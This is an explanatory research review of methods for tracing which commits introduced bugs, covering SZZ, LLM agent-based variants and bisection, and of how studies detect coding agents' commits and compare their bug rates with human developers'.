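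The table does show a large gain over the original SZZ. A comparison with LLM4SZZ, a 2025 method that asks a language model to choose among the commits found by blame, suggests that the gain comes from searching and not only from a better model. When both methods used GPT-5-mini, AgentSZZ reached an F1 of 0.75 on Linux and LLM4SZZ reached 0.59. The agents' advantage was largest in the cases that blame handles worst. AgentSZZ found 37% of the bug-introducing commits when the cause was in another file, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ, and 64% compared with 41% when the fix only added lines.

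Recall on the Apache fixes is low partly because each fix has 1.46 true causes on average. A system that names one commit per fix can't get recall above 0.68.

These systems still make mistakes that are hard to spot. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's wrong answers and found that in 35 the agent had chosen a related commit that was near the true one or came after it. The agent had reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so discarding its less confident answers would remove few of the errors. Simple-SZZ-Agent searches only the history of files that the fix touched, so it cannot find the true commit if that commit changed none of them, which was the case for 5.5% of the Linux sample and 13.2% of the Apache fixes.

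Some answers counted as wrong may be correct. Risse and Böhme inspected 13 answers marked wrong and thought three had a questionable label, though they are not kernel developers and couldn't be sure.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The code and commit histories of the Linux kernel and the Apache projects are public, and language models train on public code. Since 2013, Linux developers have marked many fixes with a "Fixes:" line that names the commit that introduced the bug. All three teams removed these lines before showing a fix to the agent, but the originals could have been in a model's training data.

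Risse and Böhme tested whether Simple-SZZ-Agent was relying on "Fixes:" lines remembered from training. They collected 100 Linux fixes published between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of their model, Claude Opus 4.5, ended. If the agent had been relying on memory, its score should have dropped on these fixes, but its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.81 on the older ones. The original SZZ scored 0.56 on the new fixes and 0.54 on the older ones, so the new fixes weren't much easier.

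The fixes were new, but the commits that introduced the bugs were often older, and the model may have seen those commits and much of the surrounding code in training. That familiarity could help it recognise a suspicious change even if it had never seen the answer. Ruling this out would require projects whose whole history is newer than the model or was never public. Until someone tests the agents on such projects, the scores on Linux are weak evidence of how well they would do on a company's private code.

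The other two teams ran no such test, and one of AgentSZZ's results is concerning. To see which components matter, Lyu and colleagues took away all the agent's tools, leaving it with only the cleaned-up fix. Git identifies commits by long strings of random-looking characters, which a model can't guess, so the agent should have found almost none. Its F1 did fall almost to zero on the GitHub and Apache data, but on Linux it was 0.16, with a recall of 12.5%. Either GPT-5-mini had memorized some of the identifiers or the cleaned-up messages still contained some. Both would inflate AgentSZZ's Linux score, perhaps by several points, though the agent with tools might have found many of those commits anyway.

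A more practical worry is that the agents depend partly on good commit messages. When Risse and Böhme hid the fix's message from SZZ-Agent, leaving only the code changes, its F1 on the new Linux fixes fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Kernel developers tend to explain their fixes at length, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to performance in a project where the typical message is "fix bug".

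### Running a failing test across history

All the methods above infer where a bug came from by reading. If a test exposes the bug, an investigator can instead run that test on old versions of the code. This is called bisection, and Git's built-in command for it is `git bisect`.

In the date-parser history, the test calls `parse_date("5 March 2026")` and passes on commit 1 but fails on commit 4. Bisection runs the test on a commit in the middle, say commit 3. The test fails there, so commit 2 or 3 must have introduced the bug. The test also fails on commit 2, and since it passed on commit 1, commit 2 broke the function. If commit 4 had renamed the variable, the result would be the same, because renaming doesn't change what the function returns. Each run halves the range, so a history of 1,000 commits takes about ten runs.

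This is a practical version of the perfect test that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues imagined. A test that passes on an older version is also direct evidence that the feature once worked, whereas SZZ returns a commit whether or not it ever did. If the test fails all the way back to the commit that created the feature, the bug probably isn't a regression, or else something outside the repository caused it.

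The difficulty is running a new test on old code. Developers usually write the test along with the fix, perhaps years after the bug appeared, and the test may call helper functions that didn't exist then. Many old versions no longer build at all. Song, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *RegMiner*, automated the process for Java. Their tool looks for a test that gives four results in order:

- It passes just before the bug-introducing commit.
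- It fails on the bug-introducing commit.
- It still fails just before the fix.
- It passes after the fix.

The last two results are the definition of a fail-to-pass test, so the tool starts by collecting commits that added one. Searching the history behind each of these would take too long, so it ranks them first. If each earlier change to the relevant code had a probability p of breaking the feature, the chance that at least one of N changes did so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.05, that is 10% after two changes and 64% after twenty, so the tool looks first at bugs in code that people have changed often. (The full formula also weights each function by how closely it relates to the test.)

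Next, RegMiner copies the test into an old version along with any helper code that is missing there. It must leave out the code that the fix changed, because copying the repair too would make the test pass where it should fail. It also makes small adjustments for older versions of Java. It then bisects the history, and when it reaches a version that can't be built or can't run the test, it moves away in steps of one, two, four and so on until it finds a version that works. If it finds none, it skips that bug.

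In eight weeks, RegMiner searched 147 projects and found 1,035 regressions among 6,253 bug fixes, or about one in six. The true share is probably higher, because the tool misses many regressions. Song, Wu and colleagues tested it on 50 known regressions and 50 other bugs. It found 28 of the regressions and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. Of the 22 it missed, 16 were in projects whose build set-up it couldn't handle.

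Two graduate students then checked 90 of the 1,035 by hand and judged 89 to be real. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, in which the test ran very different code in the old and new versions, so the error rate across all 1,035 may be lower. In the one false alarm, the test checked that an HTML parser left certain special characters alone. A much older version passed only because it didn't yet have the feature that converts special characters, so no working behavior had been broken.

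### What each route needs and misses

| | Original SZZ | Agent search | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A known fix | A known fix | A test that fails because of the bug |
| Also needs | Only the version history | A capable model and, ideally, an informative commit message | Old versions that build and can run the test |
| Typically misses | Fixes that only add lines, causes in other files, bugs hidden by later edits | Some causes in other files, and some commits that have close lookalikes | Bugs without a test, projects that are hard to build |
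| Shows that the behaviour once worked | No | No | Yes, unless the test passed by accident |

AgenticSZZ depends on a capable model. When Shi and colleagues ran it with two small open models, it did worse on all three data sets than a simple rule that picks the latest commit found by blame. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its F1 on Linux rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

Bisection gives the stronger evidence for measuring regressions. When RegMiner reports a regression, it is almost always right, while even the best agents name the wrong commit for roughly one fix in five on most of these data sets. But bisection only works for bugs that someone wrote a test for, in projects that still build, and these are a narrow and unrepresentative subset of bugs. A study that used only bisection would reveal little about badly tested code, where silent regressions are most likely.

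An investigator can combine the two methods by having an agent propose a commit, then running the fix's test on that commit and its parent. If the test passes on the parent and fails on the commit, those two runs confirm the agent's answer without a search through the whole history. If it fails on both, either an earlier commit introduced the bug or the behaviour never worked, and bisection can show which. Where no test will run, the agent's answer can't be confirmed this way, so a study should count those cases separately and have people who know the project check a sample.

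## Identifying agents' commits and bug fixes in version history

To compare the bugs that agents and people introduce, researchers need to know who wrote each commit and which commits fixed bugs, since methods like SZZ start from bug fixes. Git doesn't reliably record either. The author field holds whatever name the committer's software supplies, and no field marks a commit as a bug fix. Researchers have to infer both from traces such as commit messages, and each inference has its own error rate.

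### The traces agents leave

Many agents identify themselves in their commits. Claude Code, for example, adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to the end of its commit messages by default. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, an archive that covers more than 180 million repositories, for traces like this and sorted them into four kinds.

| Trace | Example | Found for that agent, December 2024 | Correct detections of this kind, October 2025 | Correct detections of this kind, April 2026 |
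|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits | 100% | 100% |
| The commit message contains a signature | Replit | 385,668 commits | 75% | 91% |
| The author's name carries a tag, such as "(aider)" | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 79% | 87% |
| The project contains the agent's configuration file, but few or no commits show its use | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects | not checked | 92% |

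The last two columns come from 495 detections that the researchers checked by hand. Some of the incorrect detections had matched people named Claude. For configuration files, a "correct" detection means only that the file belongs to that agent, and a project can contain such a file without anyone using the agent.

A study that looks for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for its account. When they also searched for signatures in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about thirty times as many. The true number is probably higher, because this count omits commits that Claude Code helped write but did not sign.

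A signature also doesn't show how much of a commit the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 correctly detected signatures and judged from commit messages and project links that 7 (4.8%) were on commits a person had written, with the agent credited as co-author. But as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, a commit contains only the end result, so it is hard to tell how closely a developer supervised the agent or edited its code.

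### Pull requests and commits reveal different agents

Other researchers look for agents in pull requests instead. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the largest public collection, AIDev, by running one GitHub search for each of five agents. They found Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch-name prefix, such as "codex/", Devin by its account, and Claude Code by its co-author line. These searches can miss pull requests too. For instance, Codex users can change the default prefix, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Much?*.

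*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the later version, which has 932,791 agent PRs from 116,211 repositories. For the 33,596 PRs in repositories with more than 100 stars, it also includes the commits, code changes, reviews, linked issues and a task-type label assigned by a GPT model. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025, so the PRs come from models that are now more than a year old.

Codex accounts for 87% of all the PRs in AIDev. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 21,799 of the 33,596 PRs in the detailed subset are from Codex and only 459 are from Claude Code. An average over "agent PRs" in AIDev therefore mostly reflects Codex.

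Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own search of commits and found almost the reverse pattern.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

They attribute the difference to how people use each tool. Codex and Cursor often work through PRs that maintainers "squash" when merging, which combines all of a PR's commits into one and can remove the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly. The two methods therefore find mostly different projects. The commit search detected only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories, and AIDev missed 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code over the same months.

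The kind of work also differs between PRs and commits. Devin uses both routes, and Khosravani and Mockus sorted its work by the type stated in each title or message. New features made up 45% of its PRs but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its PRs and 46% of its commits. The two samples come from different repositories, so some of the gap may reflect the projects. If new features and bug fixes carry different risks of regression, Devin could appear safer or more dangerous depending on whether a researcher studied its PRs or its commits.

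### Agent work in the "human" group

In most studies, the human group is whatever is left after researchers remove the agent work they can detect. Li and colleagues built AIDev's human comparison set this way, so it could include agent PRs their searches missed.

Agents' work probably often goes undetected. A developer can turn off Claude Code's signature with one setting, and some projects instruct their agents never to sign a commit. In *Promises, Perils*, Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with some marker of agent use have none on any commit. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, so this figure doesn't directly measure undetected work.

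Commit size can also help identify unmarked agent work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, compared projects created after late August 2025 with older ones. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, close to the median of 30 for marked agent commits in the older projects. The researchers think it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of the supposedly human commits. But young projects may also add code in larger pieces than mature ones, whoever writes it, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from agents.

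Unmarked agent work makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Suppose that 15% of agents' commits introduce a bug and 10% of people's do, so the true ratio is 1.5. If 30% of the "human" commits are really unmarked agent work, the bug rate in that group is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%

and the observed ratio is 15 / 11.5, or about 1.3. In general, if R is the true ratio and u is the unmarked share of the human group, the observed ratio is R / (1 + u(R − 1)).

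| Share of "human" commits that are agent work | Bug rate in the "human" group | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.43 |
| 30% | 11.5% | 1.30 |
| 60% | 13% | 1.15 |

The dilution gets worse as more developers adopt agents. A study repeated every year could show agents catching up with people only because more developers had switched off the signature.

Mistaking people's commits for agent work narrows the observed gap further. If people wrote a fifth of the commits marked as agent work, the agent group's bug rate would fall to 14%, and with the 30% dilution the observed ratio would be about 1.2.

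These calculations assume that unmarked agent commits introduce bugs as often as marked ones, but developers who remove the signature might also check and rewrite the code most carefully. If only 5% of unmarked agent commits introduced a bug, the human group's rate would be 8.5%, and the observed ratio would rise to nearly 1.8. So a researcher can't assume that the observed ratio is a lower bound.

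### The tool's name doesn't reveal its training

Even a correct label usually identifies the tool but not the model. Copilot users can choose among models from several companies, and Robbes and colleagues note in *Promises, Perils* that Copilot's traces don't record which one was used. Aider's traces do name the model, and Claude Code's default signature now does too.

No trace records how a developer trained the model. Researchers could use release dates, as Robbes and colleagues suggest, to compare the bug rates of commits by one model and its successor. But as with the Codex versions in *TensorBench*, a difference between releases wouldn't show that RL caused it. The company may also change a model without announcing it.

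### Finding the bug fixes

Researchers usually identify bug fixes in one of two ways. The simpler is to search commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug". The other is to look for an issue number in the message and check whether the project's issue tracker lists that issue as a resolved bug.

The original SZZ combines the two. When it finds a number that matches an issue, it runs four checks:

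- Someone marked the issue as fixed.
- The commit's author is the person assigned to the issue.
- The commit message contains the issue's title or description.
- The issue has one of the changed files attached.

If at least two checks succeed, SZZ labels the commit a bug fix. One successful check is enough if the message also contains a word like "fix" or clearly refers to an issue, as in "Bug #111".

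Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, tested this procedure on 38 Apache Java projects. Two researchers independently read each of the 11,295 issues that the projects had labelled as bugs and mentioned in commits. They agreed on 77% of them, and a panel of three settled the rest. When in doubt, they kept the "bug" label.

Herbold and colleagues found that, in the median project, 42.3% of issues labelled as bugs were not bugs. Most of the mislabelled issues were requests for improvements, and others concerned documentation or tests. This replicates a 2013 study by Herzig and colleagues, which found that about a third of reported bugs were something else. Herbold and colleagues also excluded extrinsic bugs, which suits a study of regressions.

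Matching numbers caused further mistakes. One developer had created a test issue called NUTCH-1 in the Nutch project, so SZZ counted any of that developer's commits that mentioned the number 1 as a fix. It also treated GitHub pull request numbers as issue numbers.

For every 100 real fixes in a typical project, SZZ found about 87 and added about 81 false ones, so nearly half of the commits it labeled as fixes were not. When Herbold and colleagues used only links between commits and issues that they had validated, they found all 100 real fixes but still had 79 false ones, because the issues themselves were mislabeled. Each false fix then leads SZZ to identify a commit as the source of a bug that never existed, and SZZ also makes errors when it traces real fixes.

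### Agents' commit messages

False fixes distort a comparison more if they affect agents and people unequally, and there are reasons to think they do. Khosravani and Mockus found fix-related words in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects, a ratio of 1.32. The ratio was 1.34 for OpenHands and 1.26 for Aider.

They conclude that developers give these agents more repair work. That is plausible, but agents may also use words like "fix" more freely. Robbes and colleagues observe that language models tend to document their work thoroughly, and longer messages are more likely to match a keyword search. An agent that commits as it works might also write "fix" when it repairs code that it wrote minutes earlier and that no user ever ran.

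On a sample of 288 commits, the keyword method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.82, much better than the precision of about one half that Herbold and colleagues found for SZZ's labels. The gap may come partly from a looser definition, since a message can describe a correction to something that Herbold and colleagues wouldn't count as a bug. Khosravani and Mockus give a single precision for all commits, but the comparison between agents and people is sensitive to any difference between the two groups. If recall were the same for both groups, but precision were 0.91 for people's messages and 0.75 for agents', the ratio of agents' real fixes to people's would be (55.4 × 0.75) / (41.8 × 0.91), or 1.09. Most of the apparent difference would then come from how the messages are worded.

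A study can check for this by having people label a random sample of each group's commits, without knowing which group a commit came from, and calculating precision and recall separately for each group. The labellers should read the code change as well as the message, because the message may be misleading.

The same ambiguity affects changes over time. After adopting Claude Code, 18 of 20 projects had a larger share of fix commits, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. That could mean the agent introduced more bugs, repaired more old ones, or described more of its work as fixing.

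### Reversions and the "preceding commit" ratio

The census also measured how often developers revert a commit, meaning they undo it with a new commit, which bears more directly on damage. They reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's, a ratio of 0.68. The ratio was 0.18 for Aider and 1.34 for OpenHands.

A reversion shows that someone noticed a problem or changed their mind, and undid the whole commit. Developers can instead repair a faulty commit with a later one, and they can't revert a silent regression until they discover it. So Claude Code's low reversion rate is mildly encouraging, but it could also mean that people look less closely at its work.

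For the other measure, Khosravani and Mockus took each human commit they had labelled as a fix by keyword and looked at the previous commit to the same file. They calculated how often an agent had written that previous commit, then divided by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means an agent's commits come just before human fixes less often than expected from its share of commits. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

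The preceding-commit method is cruder than SZZ, which at least traces the lines that the fix edited. In the date-parser history, commit 5 fixed the bug that commit 2 introduced, but the previous commit to the file was commit 4, which added an unrelated function. The method would attribute the bug to the author of commit 4.

Khosravani and Mockus checked the method against line-level blame on 357 pairs of a fix and a file, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible. Blame attributed only 1.1% of the pairs, or about four, to an agent, so the high agreement is weak evidence for the method. Attributing every pair to a person would have produced about the same agreement.

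The ratio can also fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a project with 1,000 human commits adopts an agent, then gains 500 commits from the agent and 500 from people. The agent's share of all commits is 25%. If people's fixes are spread evenly over their own commits, two-thirds of those fixes date from before the agent arrived and can't follow an agent's commit. About half of the remaining third will, or 17% of the total. The ratio is then 0.67 even if the agent is as reliable as the people. A study can avoid this by starting both counts when the project adopts the agent. The measure also leaves out bugs that an agent introduced and an agent later fixed.

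Finally, the archive lacks between 15% and 46% of the more recent commits, so the previous commit on record is often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on code quality. The ratios are evidence against the idea that these agents cause far more bugs than people do, but they are too rough to support the opposite conclusion.

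## Comparing how often agents and people introduce bugs

In 2026, several research teams published conflicting comparisons of how often agents and people introduce bugs. Tracing bugs back through version history suggests that agents introduce slightly fewer than people, consistent with the census's rough ratios. Looking for repairs in the month after a merge suggests that agents introduce more. The studies count different things, and several biases can make agents and people look different even when their work is equally reliable.

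None of the studies gives a regression rate, because they all count bugs of every kind.

### Bugs traced through the history

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with 2,275 merged human PRs from popular Python projects in AIDev. In each project, they divided the time between the first and last agent PR into quarters and drew equal numbers of agent and human PRs from each quarter. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix", ran SZZ on the matching commits, and called a PR bug-inducing if SZZ traced a bug to any of its commits.

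Agents had the lower share of bug-inducing PRs in all four quarters. The researchers measure each gap with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (authorship and bugs are unrelated) to 1. For two groups of equal size,

V = |a − h| / (2√(m(1 − m)))

where a and h are the agents' and people's bug-inducing shares and m is the average of the two. The denominator is never more than 1, so the gap can't be larger than V itself.

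| Quarter | Cramér's V | p-value | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.560 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.110 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.175 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 6.8 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Only the last quarter's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that the differences are mostly not significant. But four gaps in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them. Combining the tests with Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is too low because the method treats PRs from the same project as independent, but the data still lean towards agents.

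SZZ's errors probably make the gap between agents and people look smaller than it is. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used the version in PyDriller, a library for mining repositories, which had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in Rosa and colleagues' test. If 6% of agents' PRs and 9% of people's introduce a bug, a ratio of 0.67, SZZ would correctly flag about 4% of agents' PRs and 6% of people's. At that precision, it would also wrongly flag about 8% of all PRs. If those false flags fall equally on both groups, the measured rates would be roughly 12% and 14%, a ratio of 0.86. If they fall unequally, SZZ could understate or overstate the gap.

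A second analysis found a larger difference, but its results are unconfirmed. In the reposted blog post *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, swatiahuja describes running SZZ on 112,382 commits in 28 public repositories. The analysis compares agents and people within each repository and adjusts for lines added, lines deleted and files changed.

It reports odds ratios, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). For agents that a developer steers, such as Claude Code and Codex, the odds of introducing a bug were 0.57 times those for people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.76. If 10% of people's commits introduce a bug, then about 6% of these agents' commits would. For agents that work mostly alone, such as Devin, the ratio was 0.75, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.95.

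The second interval looks odd. A standard interval for an odds ratio is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so one from 0.43 to 0.95 should be centred on an estimate of about 0.64. A different statistical method or a typing error could explain this mismatch, but it is impossible to tell which without the underlying data.

### Repairs soon after a merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) got the opposite result from the same source of PRs. For each merged PR from AIDev's more popular repositories, they looked for a later PR that repaired it. A candidate had to merge in the same repository within 30 days, carry AIDev's "fix" label, and edit at least one of the same files, excluding files such as changelogs that nearly every PR edits.

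Two PRs can change the same file without one repairing the other, so the team checked the candidate pairs. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716. A researcher rechecked 60 of the pairs that the model had labelled direct fixes and found that 54 were correct. The table covers the period for which the team had both agent and human PRs.

| | Agents | People |
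|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs with a full 30 days of follow-up | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' PRs as for people's (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is modest, about 1.3 extra fixes per 100 merged PRs.

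Verification removed more than 80% of the PRs that seemed to need a repair. The studies that rely on SZZ had no such step, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have better evidence on bugs that surface within a month. A weakness of their evidence is that the same agent that wrote the original PR also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Some developers may merge an agent's first attempt, notice a problem and ask for another PR, whereas a person might fix the same mistake before anyone else saw it, so that it never reached the main code. The result is therefore a fair measure of how agents are used, but a less direct measure of how often they make mistakes.

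### Reversions

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of PRs that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

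The share of all PRs that were reversions fell slightly, whereas it should have risen sharply if agents had been much more careless than people. After a developer adopted AI, the share of reversions among their own PRs also fell, by 0.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored PR, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the data couldn't show whether the fix concerned the same code.

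The paper reports that, after the adoption target was announced, AI-authored PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reversions than other PRs by the same author in the same month. This figure describes how often developers used AI to undo earlier work, but it is easy to misread as how often they later undid the AI's work.

Growth in the number of PRs also makes the share that developers revert look lower than it is. If developers revert 2% of PRs one month after merging them, and the number of PRs grows by 10% a month, reversions make up only 1.8% of each month's total. He and colleagues mention this effect and add that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and these measures can't support a stronger conclusion.

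Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* that 2.66% of 33,580 agent PRs contain at least one reverting commit, from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. A commit inside a PR normally comes before the merge, so many of these commits may have undone an earlier step in the same PR. Others may have undone something already merged. The overall percentage doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't measure the share of merged agent work that developers later undid.

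Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Copilot's PRs usually contain far more commits than Codex's. More commits give a PR more chances to include a reversion, which could explain the gap between the agents even if they are equally reliable. The study's findings on why commits were reverted are more useful for understanding regressions. In a manual analysis of 500 reverting commits, the largest category was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), just ahead of code that didn't work (22.1%).

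### Problems that tools flag

Tracing and reversions both depend on someone noticing a bug, but automated tools can examine code as soon as an agent writes it. In one automated comparison, CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) counted 10.83 issues per PR in 320 PRs that showed signs of AI co-authorship, compared with 6.45 in 150 that didn't. CodeRabbit sells an AI code-review tool and recommends it in the same article, so it has an interest in the result.

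The largest gap was in readability, where AI-assisted PRs had more than three times as many issues. Logic and correctness problems, which are closer to bugs, were 75% more common. The comparison counts issues per PR, so if the AI-assisted PRs were longer, their length could account for part of the difference.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) compared code before and after 302,579 AI-authored commits using static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program. They attributed 484,366 new problems to these commits. Of these problems, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it behave wrongly. Only 1,650 commits, or about 0.5%, introduced a correctness problem.

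Some of those problems were serious. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that used a variable it had never defined, so the function crashed whenever that line ran. The maintainers took 42 days to fix the bug.

At the end of the study, 22.7% of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track were still in the code. AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed. These results don't show that agents are worse than people, because the study has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues left one out because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

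Counting flagged problems and counting traced bugs can easily give opposite results. An unused variable is flagged immediately, but it may never cause a failure that anyone needs to fix. The harmful line in the date parser is tidy code that a static analyser would not normally flag. Traced bugs are closer to regressions than flagged problems are, despite the errors in tracing them.

### Different tasks and different sizes

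Developers don't hand out work at random. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' most common tasks were documentation, dependency management and testing, and a change to documentation can hardly break a program. Suppose that agents and people are equally reliable, introducing a bug in 2% of routine changes and 15% of new features. If 60% of the agents' work is routine but only 30% of the people's is, their overall rates are

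agents: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%

people: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 15% = 11.1%

and the agents seem to introduce bugs about a third less often.

This bias probably favours agents in most open-source comparisons, but not in every setting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine work as developers used more AI. Bug fixes often involve code that has already proved fragile, so this shift could make agents look worse.

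Comparing pull requests of the same type removes only part of the bias, because a developer may still give an agent the simple bug and keep the difficult one. A study could correct for this only by giving agents and people the same tasks or by assigning tasks at random.

The size of a change also matters, because larger changes have more room for bugs. Whether agent PRs are larger than human PRs depends on the agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared sizes using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent PR is larger than a random human PR minus the chance that it is smaller. For lines changed, delta was +0.29 for Claude Code and +0.27 for Devin, but −0.17 for Copilot and −0.10 for Codex. For all agents combined, it was −0.02, which is near zero because the differences in opposite directions largely cancel out.

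The usual remedy is to adjust for size, as the unconfirmed analysis does, but this can hide harm. An agent might write 200 lines for a job that a person would do in 50, and break something with the extra 150. After adjustment, the agent may look no worse than a person who wrote 200 lines for a job that needed them, even though writing less code would have avoided the bug. A study should report the comparison both with and without the adjustment.

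A few very large PRs can also determine the result when a study counts lines. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from merged PRs to see when someone next changed them. Developers changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of people's when every PR had equal weight, but the difference was no longer significant when every line had equal weight. About a third of the commits that changed this code were bug fixes, and the share was similar for agents' code (35.6%) and people's (32.5%).

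### Review before merging

Most of these comparisons cover only merged PRs, so they measure the agent and its reviewers together. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that unmerged agent PRs tended to be larger and more invasive, and failed automated tests more often. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged only 512 of Devin's 1,355 closed PRs (38%), compared with about 85% of people's.

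If reviewers are stricter with agents than with people, comparing only merged PRs makes agents look safer than they are. Suppose each group submits 100 PRs, and 20 of the agents' and 12 of the people's contain a bug. Reviewers reject half of the agents' faulty PRs and a quarter of the people's, and merge everything else. Among merged PRs, 10 of the agents' 90 are faulty (11.1%), compared with 9 of the people's 97 (9.3%). The ratio of the agents' bug rate to the people's is 1.67 among submitted PRs but 1.20 among merged ones.

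However, reviewers may not be stricter with agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at merged PRs from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted ones were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to have had a human review. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. PRs are also often rejected for reasons unrelated to bugs. Ehsani and colleagues list duplicate PRs, unwanted features and reviewers who stopped responding.

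Someone deciding whether to let an agent work on a project may reasonably care about how often its merged patches introduce bugs, since those are the bugs users experience. To judge the model itself, an evaluator should run the same checks on every patch the model submitted, including the rejected ones.

### Fixes that escape blame

Some versions of SZZ never name a bug-fixing commit as the source of another bug. According to swatiahuja, this rule favours agents, because they do more of the fixing. The census's shares of fix-related commits, 55.4% for Claude Code and 41.8% for people, show how large the effect could be. If everyone introduced bugs at the same rate, but the method excused all of those commits while still including them in the totals, the ratio of the agent's apparent bug rate to people's would be

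(1 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.77

So the rule alone could make an equally reliable agent look 23% safer. It is particularly bad for measuring regressions because a bug fix that breaks something else is one of the main things to look for. The rule would exempt the harmful date-parser patch, for example. The swatiahuja post describes repeating every test with a stricter version of SZZ that drops the exemption, which is the right remedy. Keeping the exemption and also removing fix commits from the totals would make the ratio fair, but the study would then ignore every regression that a fix caused.

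### Bugs nobody has found yet

Researchers can only trace a bug after someone has found and fixed it. Recent changes have had less time for this, so they look safer than old ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025 and report that the share of agents' changes that introduced bugs fell over the four quarters, with a significant drop between the second and third. They suggest that developers had learned to work with agents, or that the agents had improved, but the shorter time for finding and fixing bugs in later changes could also make the share fall.

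Suppose that 20% of agents' PRs introduce a bug in every quarter, and that developers find and fix half of the remaining bugs every 60 days. After t days they have fixed a share of 1 − 2^(−t/60). In a project that used agents for the 160 days before the study ended, each quarter lasts 40 days, and a PR from the middle of each would give these results:

| Quarter | Days until the study ends | Bugs found and fixed | True bug rate | Measured bug rate |
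|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 80% | 20% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 69% | 20% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 60 | 50% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 20 | 21% | 20% | 4.1% |

The measured rate falls by three-quarters while the agents stay exactly as reliable as before.

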